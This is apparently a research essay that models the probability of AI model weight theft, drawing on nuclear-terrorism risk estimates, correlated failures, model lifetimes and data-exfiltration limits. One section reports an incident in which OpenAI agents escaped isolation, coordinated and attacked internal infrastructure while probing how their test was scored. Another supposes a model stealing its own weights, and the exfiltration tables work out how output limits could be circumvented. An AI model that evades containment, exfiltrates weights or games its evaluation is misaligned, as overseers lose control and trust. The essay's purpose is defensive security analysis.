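Guards would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of adding a second one, and a lab can limit this effect by sending reviewers fake requests and counting how many they approve. But Sagan's argument is a good reason to doubt any estimate that multiplies the failure rates of eight layers as though adding layers didn't change how people behave.

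### Twenty barriers or 29%

The closest precedent for disagreement about chains of steps is a dispute over nuclear terrorism. The political scientist John Mueller thinks a terrorist group has almost no chance of exploding a nuclear bomb. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn 2006) includes an example with a 29% chance of an attack somewhere in the world within ten years.

Mueller counts about twenty barriers that a group would have to clear. With a 50% chance at each, the chance of clearing them all is 0.5^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, which matches his figure of less than one in a million. With a one in three chance at each, the chance of clearing them all falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, cite Mueller for an annual chance of one in three billion, but multiplying the chances at each barrier gives the chance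 that a single attempt succeeds.

In a later chapter published by the Cato Institute, Mueller describes the barriers without estimating their probabilities. The group would probably have to bribe insiders to steal highly enriched uranium, get it out of the country, and set up a machine shop with skilled staff. It would then have to build a bomb that might weigh a ton, smuggle it to the target and set it off. Each stage requires more confederates, any of whom could turn on the plotters. Applied to confederates, the cumulative formula lowers the thief's chance of success. If ten confederates each have a 10% chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

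Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?* reports Mueller's argument that terrorists have to be lucky every time for a nuclear plot to succeed. He is reversing the threat the Irish Republican Army made after failing to kill Margaret Thatcher: "We only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always."

Bunn's calculation also multiplies steps, but it has far fewer of them:

1. Two capable groups each have a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, so the expected number is 0.6 attempts a year.
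2. Each attempt uses one of four routes: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market or a gift from a state. The chances of success range from 5% for a gift to 30% for insider theft, and average 20% after weighting by how often groups choose each route.
3. A group that gets a weapon or material has a 40% chance of producing a working bomb, and then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it.
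4. The chance that an attempt ends in an attack is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%. At 0.6 attempts a year, this gives 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

The result is right, although one line of the article misprints the 5% as 0.5. Bunn presents the inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to use their own. Halving both the chance of acquiring material and the chance of building a bomb from it cuts the ten-year risk to 8%.

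Other estimates at the time were even higher. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a nuclear policy blog, pointed out that a 20% annual chance compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and preferred a figure about a tenth as high.

### Which assumptions separate them?

The number of attempts explains little of the gap between Mueller's and Bunn's estimates. Mueller does think others have "substantially exaggerated" terrorists' intent and capability, according to a reply published by the Belfer Center that quotes him. Bunn himself says the known cases alone would suggest a 10% to 20% chance of an attempt per group per year. But using 15% instead of his 30% lowers his ten-year estimate only to 16%. If each of Bunn's six attempts per decade had a one in a million chance of success, the ten-year chance would be about 1 in 175,000.

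Almost all of the gap comes from the chance that an attempt succeeds. To get Bunn's 5.6% from twenty barriers, a group would need about an 87% chance of passing each one. Raising that chance from 50% to 87% makes passing all twenty almost 60,000 times more likely.

An assumption about whether a group can try again could account for this. If a group gets three independent tries at each barrier, with a 50% chance per try, it has an 87.5% chance of clearing that barrier and a 6.9% chance of clearing all twenty, slightly more than Bunn's figure. Mueller's multiplication is reasonable if the first failure exposes the plot, but its result is much too low if failures go unnoticed.

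Groups also differ in skill, so one that has cleared ten barriers is probably better than average, and its chance at the eleventh should be higher than a typical group's chance at the first. Suppose there are twenty barriers, and 1% of groups have a 90% chance at each one while the rest have 50%. The average chance at the first barrier is only 50.4%, but the chance that a randomly chosen group clears all twenty is about 1 in 800.

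Analysts also partly choose how many barriers to count. If they split a barrier that plotters have a 50% chance of passing into two barriers with a 50% chance each, the estimated chance of success halves, even though the plot is no harder. Michael Levi, who wrote a book on nuclear terrorism, considered a chain of only ten obstacles with an 80% chance of passing each, which gives an 11% chance of passing all ten.

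The absence of an attack since 2006 is only weak evidence for Mueller and against Bunn's example, because at 3.4% a year the chance of twenty years without one is about 50%. No publicly known case seems to exist of terrorists obtaining a weapon or enough material for one, and this is stronger evidence. Bunn's figures imply a 74% chance of such a case in ten years, and only a 7% chance of twenty years without one. Unless a group has succeeded in secret, Bunn probably set the probabilities of some early steps too high.

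Downes and Hobbs reject both numbers. They argue that relevant experience is too limited to support any numerical estimate, and that assigning each step a fixed probability ignores how attackers adapt. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, for example, but terrorists switched to other attacks and the overall benefit was close to zero. Downes and Hobbs still think such models are useful for finding out where people disagree.

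Stealing weights takes fewer steps than a nuclear attack, because the thief has nothing to build or detonate and needs only enough computing power to run the model. The chain for weights is therefore more like the first part of Bunn's, where an insider theft succeeds 30% of the time, than like Mueller's twenty barriers. A theft of weights can also be harder to notice, because copying leaves the originals in place, whereas Mueller relies partly on guards and accountants discovering that uranium is missing. An insider whose failed attempts look like ordinary work may get several tries at the same barrier.

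Bunn's model is also relevant to counting copies. Some earlier models gave every nuclear facility a fixed chance of theft, so the total risk rose in proportion to the number of facilities. Bunn counts attempts instead, and thinks storing a hundred times as much bomb material at one site adds very little risk. But he thinks giving more people access raises the chance of "a bad apple among them", and that thieves will choose the places with the weakest security.

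Unlike people estimating the risk of nuclear terrorism, labs can test many of the steps. For SL4, RAND recommends that a lab stage attempts to steal its own weights, both by hand and with automated tools, and occasionally test its employees' integrity. If testers got the weights out in 3 of 20 realistic attempts, the lab would have some basis for estimating a success rate near 15%, at least for thieves no more capable than the testers.

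## Whether the chances are independent

Most of the totals so far assume independence, meaning that knowing the outcome for one employee, site or attempt would not change the probability for another. That is unlikely at a real lab, because its staff log in through the same systems and rely on the same security team, and the same few governments try to recruit them.

### Limits that hold without independence

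Even if we know nothing about how the individual chances are connected, we can put two limits on the chance of at least one theft:

1. It can't be lower than the largest individual chance. If one employee has a 2% chance of stealing the weights, the chance that somebody steals them is at least 2%.
2. It can't be higher than the sum of the individual chances. Adding them up counts a year with two thieves twice, so the sum may be too high but is never too low.

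| Case | Lower limit | If independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sites at 0.5% each | 0.5% | 4.9% | 5% |
| Nevo's 50 employees at 2% each | 2% | 64% | 100% |
| 1,000 employees at 0.1% each | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |

Either of the widely separated limits in the bottom row could be the true answer. Suppose a state is certain to recruit exactly one of the 1,000 employees, each is equally likely to be recruited, and the recruit is certain to succeed. Each employee then has a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights, and the chance of a theft is 100%. If instead a theft is possible only if the lab's software has a particular flaw, there is a 0.1% chance that the flaw exists, and every employee would use it to steal the weights, then each employee still has a 0.1% chance of stealing them, but the chance of a theft is also 0.1%.

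Assuming independence gives a total much closer to the upper limit than to the lower one. If the individual chances are right, the true total can be at most about 1.6 times the independent figure (100% instead of 63%, for example), but it can be hundreds of times lower. Objections about independence therefore matter much less for a low total than for a high one. For the ten sites, no connection between them could raise the total from 4.9% to more than 5%.

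### When nobody knows how good the security is

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the imagined lab's security is good, in which case each of the 1,000 people with access has a 0.01% chance of stealing the weights this year. There is a 10% chance that security is bad, in which case each has a 0.91% chance. The total works out as follows:

1. The average chance per person is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.91%, or 0.1%.
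2. If security is good, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%.
3. If security is bad, it is 1 − 0.9909^1000, or 99.99%.
4. The overall chance is 0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 99.99%, or about 19%.

Putting the average of 0.1% into the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one theft. The expected number of thefts is 1 in both calculations. But when the cases are calculated separately, most of that expected number comes from the bad case, in which the lab would lose its weights about nine times in a year. The eight thefts after the first raise the expected number without raising the chance of at least one theft.

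The employees' chances in this example are connected, even if no employee influences another, because we are unsure whether security is bad, which affects all of them. If we learned that one employee had stolen the weights, the chance that security is bad would rise from 10% to 91%, and our estimate for each colleague would rise from 0.1% to about 0.8%.

The drop from 63% to 19% is an example of Jensen's inequality. On a graph of the total chance against the chance per person, the curve rises steeply at first and flattens as it approaches 100%. With a curve of this shape, the average total chance across several possible chances per person is never higher than the total chance calculated from their average. Shared uncertainty therefore always lowers the total if the average chance per person stays the same.

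Allowing for the possibility that security is bad can still raise someone's estimate, because people often start from the value they think most likely instead of the average. An analyst who thinks security is probably good might use 0.01% and get 9.5%. Including the 10% chance that security is bad would double the answer to 19%.

### A wider range of possible rates

The example allows only two values for p, the chance per person. To allow for any value from 0% to 100%, statisticians often use a beta distribution. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and its average is a/(a + b). The number of thefts then has a beta-binomial distribution, and the chance that none of n employees steals the weights is

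b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

Each fraction is the chance that one more employee doesn't steal the weights, given that nobody before them did. The fractions get closer to 1 because each employee who doesn't steal adds a little evidence that p is low. For 1,000 employees with a = 1 and b = 999, the product is 999/1000 × 1000/1001 × … × 1998/1999. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 999/1999, so the chance of at least one theft is about 50%.

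The average is 0.1% in every row of this table, but the uncertainty about p increases down the rows:

| Values of a and b | Chance that p is below 1 in 100,000 | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| None (p is exactly 0.1%) | 0% | 63% |
| 1 and 999 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1 and 99.9 | 53% | 21% |
| 0.01 and 9.99 | 92% | 4.6% |

The third row may reasonably describe the uncertainty of someone who can't say whether p is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. For that person, 21% is a better answer than 63%. Laplace's method gave 54% instead of 69% for five labs over five years for the same reason, as it starts from a beta distribution with a and b both equal to 1.

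Shared uncertainty also makes near-certainty hard to justify. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab's protections work well enough to keep its total risk for the year at 5% or less. The overall chance of a theft that year then can't exceed 90.5% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05), even if theft is certain otherwise. Someone who is 99% sure of a theft must be almost sure that the protections don't work that well.

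The same uncertainty means that the chances in different years are not independent. If the imagined lab's security stays either good or bad for five years, the chance of at least one theft over that period is about 45%. Treating each year as an independent 19% chance would give 64%, and using the average of 0.1% per person per year would give 99.3%. One year known to be free of thefts would almost rule out bad security, because a badly protected lab would average nine thefts a year.

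### When some employees are riskier than others

Known differences between employees have the opposite effect, but it is usually tiny. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 employees have a 0.91% chance each and the other 900 have a 0.01% chance each, so the average is again 0.1%. If their choices are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9909^100 × 0.9999^900, or 63.4%, compared with 63.2% if everyone had a 0.1% chance.

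The example of good and bad security used the same figures, but there a 10% chance that every employee was risky brought the total down to 19%. Here, 10% of employees are certain to be risky, and the total hardly changes. The lab doesn't need to know which 100 they are, as long as it knows how many there are.

The total rises because concentrating the risk in fewer people makes it less likely that two of them steal the weights in the same year, so fewer of the expected thefts are repeats. The effect is noticeable only when a few people have very high chances of stealing the weights. The total would be 65% if ten employees had a 10% chance each and nobody else had any, and 100% if a single employee were certain to steal them.

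### Common causes

Reliability engineers have long dealt with failures that share a cause. A power plant may have two emergency pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks, but the same flood or maintenance mistake can disable both. In the simplest method, the beta-factor model, engineers assume that a fixed share of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable every pump at once.

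Suppose each of two pumps has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and a tenth of that chance comes from causes that disable both. If the failures were independent, the chance of both pumps failing would be 0.01%. But the common causes alone have a 0.1% chance of disabling both, and separate failures add 0.9% squared, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, nearly 11 times the independent figure. Similarly, when layers of security share a cause of failure, the chance that they all fail can be much higher than if they were independent.

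Common causes have the opposite effect on the chance of at least one theft. A pair of pumps fails only if both fail, whereas a lab loses its weights if any one thief succeeds. The table applies the beta-factor model to 1,000 employees with a 0.1% chance each:

| Share of each employee's chance that comes from a common cause | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 50% | 39% |
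| 90% | 9.6% |

A common cause that accounts for a tenth of the risk makes the pumps about 11 times as likely to fail together, but it barely changes the chance of a theft. Common causes would greatly reduce that chance only if they accounted for most of each employee's risk.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause affects everybody or nobody. The more flexible binomial failure rate model assumes that shocks occur occasionally and that each component has some chance of failing when one does. For a lab, a shock might be a flaw in the system that controls access to the weights. Suppose such a flaw has a 5% chance of occurring in a given year, and each of the 1,000 employees would then have a 2% chance of using it to steal the weights. Each employee's overall chance is 0.1%, as before, but the chance of at least one theft is 5%.

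In this case, halving the number of people with access would barely reduce the risk of theft, because 500 people would still be nearly certain to include a thief whenever the flaw appeared. Halving the chance of the flaw would cut the risk in half. The same reasoning applies to copies of the model that run under one site's controls.

### What an intelligent attacker changes

Spies look for the most vulnerable employees, so the chance of a theft depends on how well they can identify them. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people with access would each have a 5% chance of completing a theft if a recruiter approached them, and the other 980 would each have a 0.2% chance. A state has time to approach ten people this year. If it picks them at random, the chance of a theft is about 3%. If it can identify the vulnerable 20 and approaches ten of them, the chance is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If only half of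 its picks are vulnerable, the chance is 23%.

Selection therefore raises the total, and an estimate based on the average employee can be far too low. Selection also affects which precautions work. If the lab halved the number of people with access at random, about ten vulnerable people would remain, and a well-informed state could approach those ten. If the lab could identify the 20 vulnerable people and remove their access, the chance would fall from 40% to 2%.

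The limits in the first table still hold when an attacker chooses targets, but only if each individual chance takes that choice into account. The ten people the state approaches have a 5% chance each, and everyone else has none. The average chance for all 1,000 people is the wrong number to put into the formula.

Learning from failed attempts also raises the total. If each lab's own risk stays the same, reusing one method against several labs makes it less likely that any weights are stolen, but much more likely that every leading model is. Suppose five labs each have a 5% chance of losing their weights this year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 23%, and the chance that all five labs lose their weights is about 1 in 3.2 million. If all the risk comes from one flaw that the labs share, both chances are 5%.

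A thief who has the weights may have no reason to steal them again. Stopping after one success reduces the expected number of thefts but doesn't change the chance of at least one, because the first theft has already happened. With six attempts at 5% each, the expected number falls from 0.30 to about 0.26. Someone who ignored the decision to stop and put 0.26 into the cumulative formula would get a total of 23%, slightly below the true figure of 26%.

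Defenders also react, which lowers the total chance of theft. A lab that detects an attempt on one site can fix the same weakness at all of its sites and warn other labs. Suppose the lab notices half of all failed attempts and, after noticing one, cuts the chance that each later attempt succeeds from 5% to 1%. Six attempts then have a 13% chance of producing a theft, half the chance for a lab that never reacts.

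OpenAI's response to its AI agents (models that take actions themselves to carry out tasks) shows that noticing an attack may not be enough to stop it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, responders discovered on 5 July 2026 that agents had taken over an internal service. The company took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Staff had seen signs of the wider problem in May, but the leaders who handled the July response didn't realise how significant it was.

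OpenAI reacted much more strongly to another alert on 19 July. It stopped the tests, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible and locking down their weights. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It later moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It also reported the flaws to the company that makes the software and helped check the fixes, which could protect that company's other customers.

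Assuming that a lab will tighten its security after every failed attempt makes an estimate too optimistic, because the lab would have to notice the attempt, understand it and fix more than the weakness the attacker used.

### Counting the same theft more than once

Someone could combine the three versions of the argument into an even larger calculation by multiplying employees, copies and years. The imagined lab has 1,000 people with access and 10,000 running copies, which over five years makes 50 million combinations of a person, a copy and a year. If each combination has a one in ten million chance of producing a theft, the expected number of thefts is 5 and the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

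With 10,000 copies, even a one-in-ten-million chance per copy implies that each person has a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights each year. The 0.1% figure is the one that needs evidence, because dividing it among the copies and then multiplying by the number of copies adds no information.

Multiplying a person's total chance of stealing the weights by the number of copies greatly overstates the risk. If that chance is 0.01% per year, 10,000 copies would imply one expected theft per employee per year, or 1,000 thefts a year from 1,000 employees. But each theft involves one copy at one moment, and a theft by several people working together is still one theft.

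A good test of whether to multiply by a count is whether doubling it would roughly double the expected number of thefts. Doubling the number of similar employees might do this if attackers have time to approach the new ones too, and doubling the number of years would if the rate stayed the same, so person-years are a valid unit. The lab has 5,000 person-years over five years, which at 0.01% each gives 0.5 expected thefts and a 39% chance of at least one. Doubling the number of copies in the same data halls would hardly change the chance of a theft through any given employee, so person-copy-years are not a valid unit. If a new copy does make theft easier, the right adjustment is to raise the rate per person-year.

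Person-years aren't fully independent either, because someone who is honest this year will probably be honest next year. Suppose each employee independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights, and those who are willing have a 10% chance of doing so each year, while the rest never would. The average is still 0.01% per person-year, but if the same 1,000 people stay for five years, the chance of at least one theft is 34% instead of 39%. Replacing some of them with new hires would move it back towards 39%.

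Combining separate estimates can also count the same theft twice. In earlier examples, the imagined lab's annual chance of a theft was 4.9% when calculated from its 10 sites, and also 4.9% when calculated from its 1,000 people with access. Treating these as independent risks gives a combined chance of 9.5%. But an employee who steals the weights takes them from a site, so if the site estimate already includes every theft by an employee, the total is still 4.9%. An analyst can avoid the overlap by putting each possible theft into exactly one category, such as thefts with an insider's help and thefts without it.

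### AI agents that share weights

AI agents with access to a lab's systems can pose a risk similar to that from human insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive work as insider risks, because the models have authorised access and could misuse it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) includes the theft of weights by "a rogue human or AI" among the dangers of using models inside a lab.

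Two agents running the same model have the same weights, so they are likely to respond to the same situation in similar ways. The per-employee formula is therefore even less suitable for agents than for people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model would try to steal its own weights if it had the opportunity, and that every agent running it would behave the same way. With 1,000 agents, the chance of at least one attempt is still 1%. If the agents acted independently, it would be almost 100%. But if an attempt occurs, all 1,000 agents may take part.

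The Hugging Face attack is the best-known case of many agents acting together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which involved the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was not a confirmed theft of model weights, and the agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored.

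OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 were an atypical sample because they were the ones that had found each other. Shared weights are only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set that none of the company's models had solved, which left many agents stuck in the same way. It also reports that agents adopted goals from one another.

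Agents with the same weights can behave differently in different circumstances. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The number of agents therefore still matters somewhat. If a model misbehaves only in rare situations, running more agents on more varied tasks makes it more likely that one will encounter such a situation.

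The risks from human and AI insiders also overlap. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could hijack a well-behaved AI and have it hand over its weights to a foreign government. An estimate that included this under both employees and agents would count the same theft twice.

Similar behaviour is a particular problem when one agent has to approve another's request. If two agents run the same model and there is a 0.5% chance that it would help with a theft, the chance that both would help could be close to 0.5%. For two people who each had a 0.5% chance of helping and decided independently, it would be 1 in 40,000. A person or a differently trained model would be a better second approver, though the other model might still share some of the first one's training data and weaknesses.

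## How short model lifetimes limit the exposure

If a spy needs two years to steal the world's best model, several better ones may have appeared by then. The risk to any particular model therefore depends on both the annual rate of theft and how long its weights are worth stealing.

### Three lifetimes

Researchers can measure how long a model leads its rivals, how long it stays ahead of models that anyone can download, and how long its developer keeps it in service.

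The most capable AI model now keeps its lead only briefly. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index of capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 successive models held the top score, with a median and mean lead of about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. GPT-4, which led before that period, had held the top score for 352 days.

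Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. It acknowledges that counting only statistically significant improvements would make several leads moderately longer.

The count also starts at release, but a thief can steal a model earlier. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Someone who stole the weights at the announcement could have used them almost four months before the public could, a gap longer than any lead since GPT-4's.

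People have little reason to steal a model once they can download an equally good one for free. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

The four-month estimate may be too short for some models. It measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open models, but a thief cares about how long a new closed model will stay ahead, which can be longer. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on the index, but it came out more than eight months later. Open models are also further behind on tests with secret questions, by roughly eight to ten months.

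Developers usually keep a model in service well after it has lost the lead:

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| GPT-5.1, in ChatGPT | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |

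The withdrawal dates come from Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic's list of retired models, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

A model can stay on OpenAI's servers after it leaves ChatGPT. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, it kept both available through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5 had left the API while paying ChatGPT users could still choose it. Similarly, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a "deprecated" model as one that still works but that Anthropic no longer recommends.

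A longer time in service gives a thief more opportunity, because the weights are on connected machines, often at several sites. But it is a poor guide to what the weights are worth. By the time Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, many better models were available.

### The chance of theft within each lifetime

Suppose thieves steal the imagined lab's current weights at an annual rate of 0.2. This is pessimistic, since it is above the upper bound of 0.15 from 20 lab-years without a known theft. For a seven-week lead, the chance of a theft is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 7/52), or 2.7%. Longer periods give higher chances:

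| Period in which a theft would matter | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Seven weeks, the median lead | 2.7% |
| Four months, the average lag of open models | 6.4% |
| Six months | 9.5% |
| One year, about as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in service | 18% |
| Five years | 63% |

The security is equally bad in every row, but the figure in the last row is about 24 times as high as the figure in the first. The first row applies to someone worried about losing one particular model while it leads, and the last applies to someone worried about losing any model over five years.

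Counting the time before release makes a large difference to the first row. If the lab finishes a model three months before releasing it, and the model then leads for seven weeks, a thief has about 20 weeks and the chance of theft rises to 7.4%. A lab that wants to benefit from short lifetimes should therefore protect its unreleased models especially well. These models may also be more valuable to a rival, who can't use them without stealing them.

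### Letting the value fall gradually

A fixed window treats a model as fully valuable until the last day and worthless the day after. It is more realistic to let the value decline. If the value halves every h years, a model of age t is worth e^(−kt) of its original value, where k = 0.693/h. The expected loss from the first theft takes three steps:

1. The chance that the first theft happens in a very short period dt, at age t, is re^(−rt) × dt, where r is the annual rate.
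2. Multiplying this by the remaining value gives re^(−(r + k)t) × dt.
3. Adding up over all ages gives r/(r + k).

The result is the average share of a new model's value that a thief obtains. At an annual rate of 0.2:

| Time for the value to halve | Expected share of the value stolen |
|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 3.7% |
| Four months | 8.8% |
| One year | 22% |
| Five years | 59% |
| It never falls | 100% |

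If the lab stores the weights forever and the rate stays at 0.2, someone is certain to steal them eventually. But if the weights' value halves every four months, the expected loss is only 8.8% of what they were worth when new, and about nine-tenths of that loss comes from the first year. Most of the cumulative chance of theft comes from later years, when the model is worth very little.

The four-month half-life is a guess based on how quickly open models catch up, and a model's value may never fall to zero. Suppose a fifth of the value is permanent because the model has some ability that stays dangerous or useful, while the rest halves every four months. The expected loss over five years is 20% of the original value, more than twice what it would be without the permanent part. People who agree about the rate of theft can therefore disagree about the harm if they differ on how much value old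 models keep.

### Can a thief finish in time?

A theft takes preparation, someone or something inside the lab, and time to move the data. State operations in RAND's two highest classes last from a year to several years, much longer than a model typically keeps its lead.

Suppose a state starts planning on the day the lab releases a model. It prepares for six months, takes three more to recruit an employee, and then needs 200 days to move the weights out. It finishes almost 16 months after the release. If the model's value halves every four months, about 7% of that value is left by then.

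If the state has already prepared and recruited someone, it needs only the 200 days of copying, and 32% of the value is left. If it can also cut the copying time to 20 days, 89% is left. Short lifetimes therefore protect well against a thief who starts from nothing, but poorly against one who is already inside and can copy quickly.

The copying time depends on how much data can leave the site each day and how much of the model the thief needs. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying a full 2-terabyte set of weights takes 200 days. If those weights are 16-bit, a 4-bit copy would be 0.5 terabytes and take 50 days.

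Even this may be too reassuring. RAND points out that many models consist of parts called experts, only some of which work on any given request, so a thief might get dangerous capabilities from perhaps a quarter of the weights. It advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the stored size. For this model, that means 0.2 terabytes or less:

| Limit on outgoing data | Full set (2 TB) | 4-bit set (0.5 TB) | RAND's cautious size (0.2 TB) |
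|---|---|---|---|
| None (220 MB a second, as in the LLaMA leak) | 2.5 hours | 38 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days | 20 days |
| 50 GB a month | 40 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the full size a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

RAND proposes the 5% limit for sites at SL4 and the 50-gigabyte limit for fully isolated networks at SL5. Without a limit, a thief who has reached the weights can copy them out in hours, so the model's short lifetime hardly matters. Under the 5% limit, copying out even the smallest version would take longer than almost any model stays valuable.

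Limits on individual users can also fail if several users work together. For researchers at SL3 who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a monthly allowance of one gigabyte each and a cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. At that rate, one account would take about 17 years to move 0.2 terabytes, but all 50 together would take four months. A spy is unlikely to recruit 50 researchers, but a hacker who breaks into the system that manages the accounts might control them all.

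RAND's experts may have debated output limits so heatedly partly because they had different kinds of site in mind. At roughly four bytes per token, the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek's models generated in a day come to about 670 gigabytes of text. A similar service using a 2-terabyte model under the 5% limit would use up its yearly allowance in under four hours.

A strict limit therefore seems impractical for a popular public service, unless the lab separates the machines holding the weights from its users in some way the limit doesn't cover. A site used only for training or research could operate under a much lower limit, because researchers usually need results rather than terabytes of raw data. The lower limit would protect unreleased models, but thieves could wait until the lab copied the weights to its public service.

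Smuggling weights out through a public service's text output can be harder than sending them over an unrestricted connection. RAND recommends monitoring for large amounts of unreadable output, which might contain stolen weights. A thief could disguise the data as ordinary text, but that would make it larger and slower to send.

Smaller models could also weaken output limits. Dean expects leading models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink, as AI finds more efficient ways to build them. If a model with the same abilities were one-fifth the size, a thief could copy it five times faster under a limit set in gigabytes. A limit set as a percentage of the model's size would shrink with the model, but this would also reduce how much data the lab could send out for its own work.

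### Access that outlasts the model

When a lab replaces its leading model, its compromised insiders don't leave. A hidden way into its network may also survive, especially if the lab stores the new weights in the same place. The annual rate of theft therefore depends mainly on the lab rather than on any one model.

Releasing models more often lowers the chance that each one is stolen while it leads, but not the chance that at least one is. Suppose a lab always has the leading model and replaces it every seven weeks, so that it has about 37 leading models in five years. At an annual theft rate of 0.2, each has only a 2.7% chance of being stolen while it leads. The chance that a thief gets at least one of them is still 63%, the same as if the lab had kept a single model for all five years.

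The lead moves between labs. If the lab leads only half the time, the chance that someone steals one of its models while it is ahead falls to 39%. But a state with access to several labs can steal from whichever one is ahead.

Frequent replacement does reduce the total risk if the thief has to repeat much of the work each time. For example, the lab might give every model new encryption keys, new storage and a new list of authorised staff. Suppose an insider working for a state then needs ten weeks to reach and copy each new model, but each model leads for only seven. The insider always finishes three weeks after the model has lost its lead. The state still gets each model before open models catch up, which takes four months on average. This might satisfy a state that wants a better model than it can download, but not one that wants the best in the world.

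Thefts can also come in groups when a thief has lasting access. If a state gains access at a rate of 0.04 a year and takes five models each time before the lab notices, the lab still loses an average of 0.2 models a year. The chance of any theft in five years falls from 63% to about 18%, but a theft would do much more damage, because the state would get a series of models and could keep up with the lab for months.

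AI 2027's readers and contributors have argued about how often China could steal model weights. In the scenario, China steals one leading model, Agent-2, but not its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. One reader thought it naive to assume that China could steal weights only once or twice, because it already had insiders who knew the lab's systems, and China could also learn from the models' answers.

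One of the people behind the scenario agreed that a second theft was very plausible and called the choice a toss-up. They settled on a single theft mainly because the lab and the US government could quickly make another one harder and slower, and because China was only two or three months behind, so another stolen model would have helped it little by the time the operation finished.

Another contributor, who had commented on a draft, pointed out that the scenario has only three main models before the lab's security becomes very good in December 2027, so losing two would mean losing most of them. AI also improves so quickly that operations lasting months can happen only a few times before very powerful systems arrive. Even so, this contributor guessed that China would probably have stolen full weights again. The main reason was growing doubt about output limits, because models seemed to be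 getting smaller and easier to compress.

The point about time is right, but it doesn't by itself make theft unlikely. If three operations of three months each fit before the decisive model, and each independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is 14%. At 30% each, it is 66%. A state can also run operations at the same time, or prepare them years before the model exists. The lack of time is a strong argument only if operations must happen one after another and most fail.

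Rapid AI progress may also make each theft more valuable. If a stolen model helps a state's researchers build the next one, the state keeps some of the benefit after the stolen model is out of date. A curve based only on when better models appear omits this benefit, so it underestimates the value of a theft to a serious competitor.

### When an old model still matters

Slower AI progress would give thieves more time to steal a model before open models match it. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best open models have recently been about 8 points behind. At 14 points a year, they would take about seven months to match today's best closed model. At 6 points a year, the rate for models that don't use step-by-step reasoning, they would take 16 months. With an annual theft rate of 0.2, the longer wait would raise the chance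 of a theft from 11% to 23%. GPT-4 led for almost a year, which shows that progress at the top can be slow even when many companies are competing.

A thief who is far behind has more to gain from an old model. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If a stolen model were valuable to the Chinese government only until Chinese companies matched it, the chance of a theft within that time would be 11% for the average gap and 21% for the longest.

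But being far behind matters less if good models are free. A government with no AI industry can already download an open model, and many of the best ones are Chinese. Stealing a closed model would add only the capabilities that open models lack. For such a government, the exposure window for a leading closed model might be long, but there would be no reason to steal the model once open models had overtaken it.

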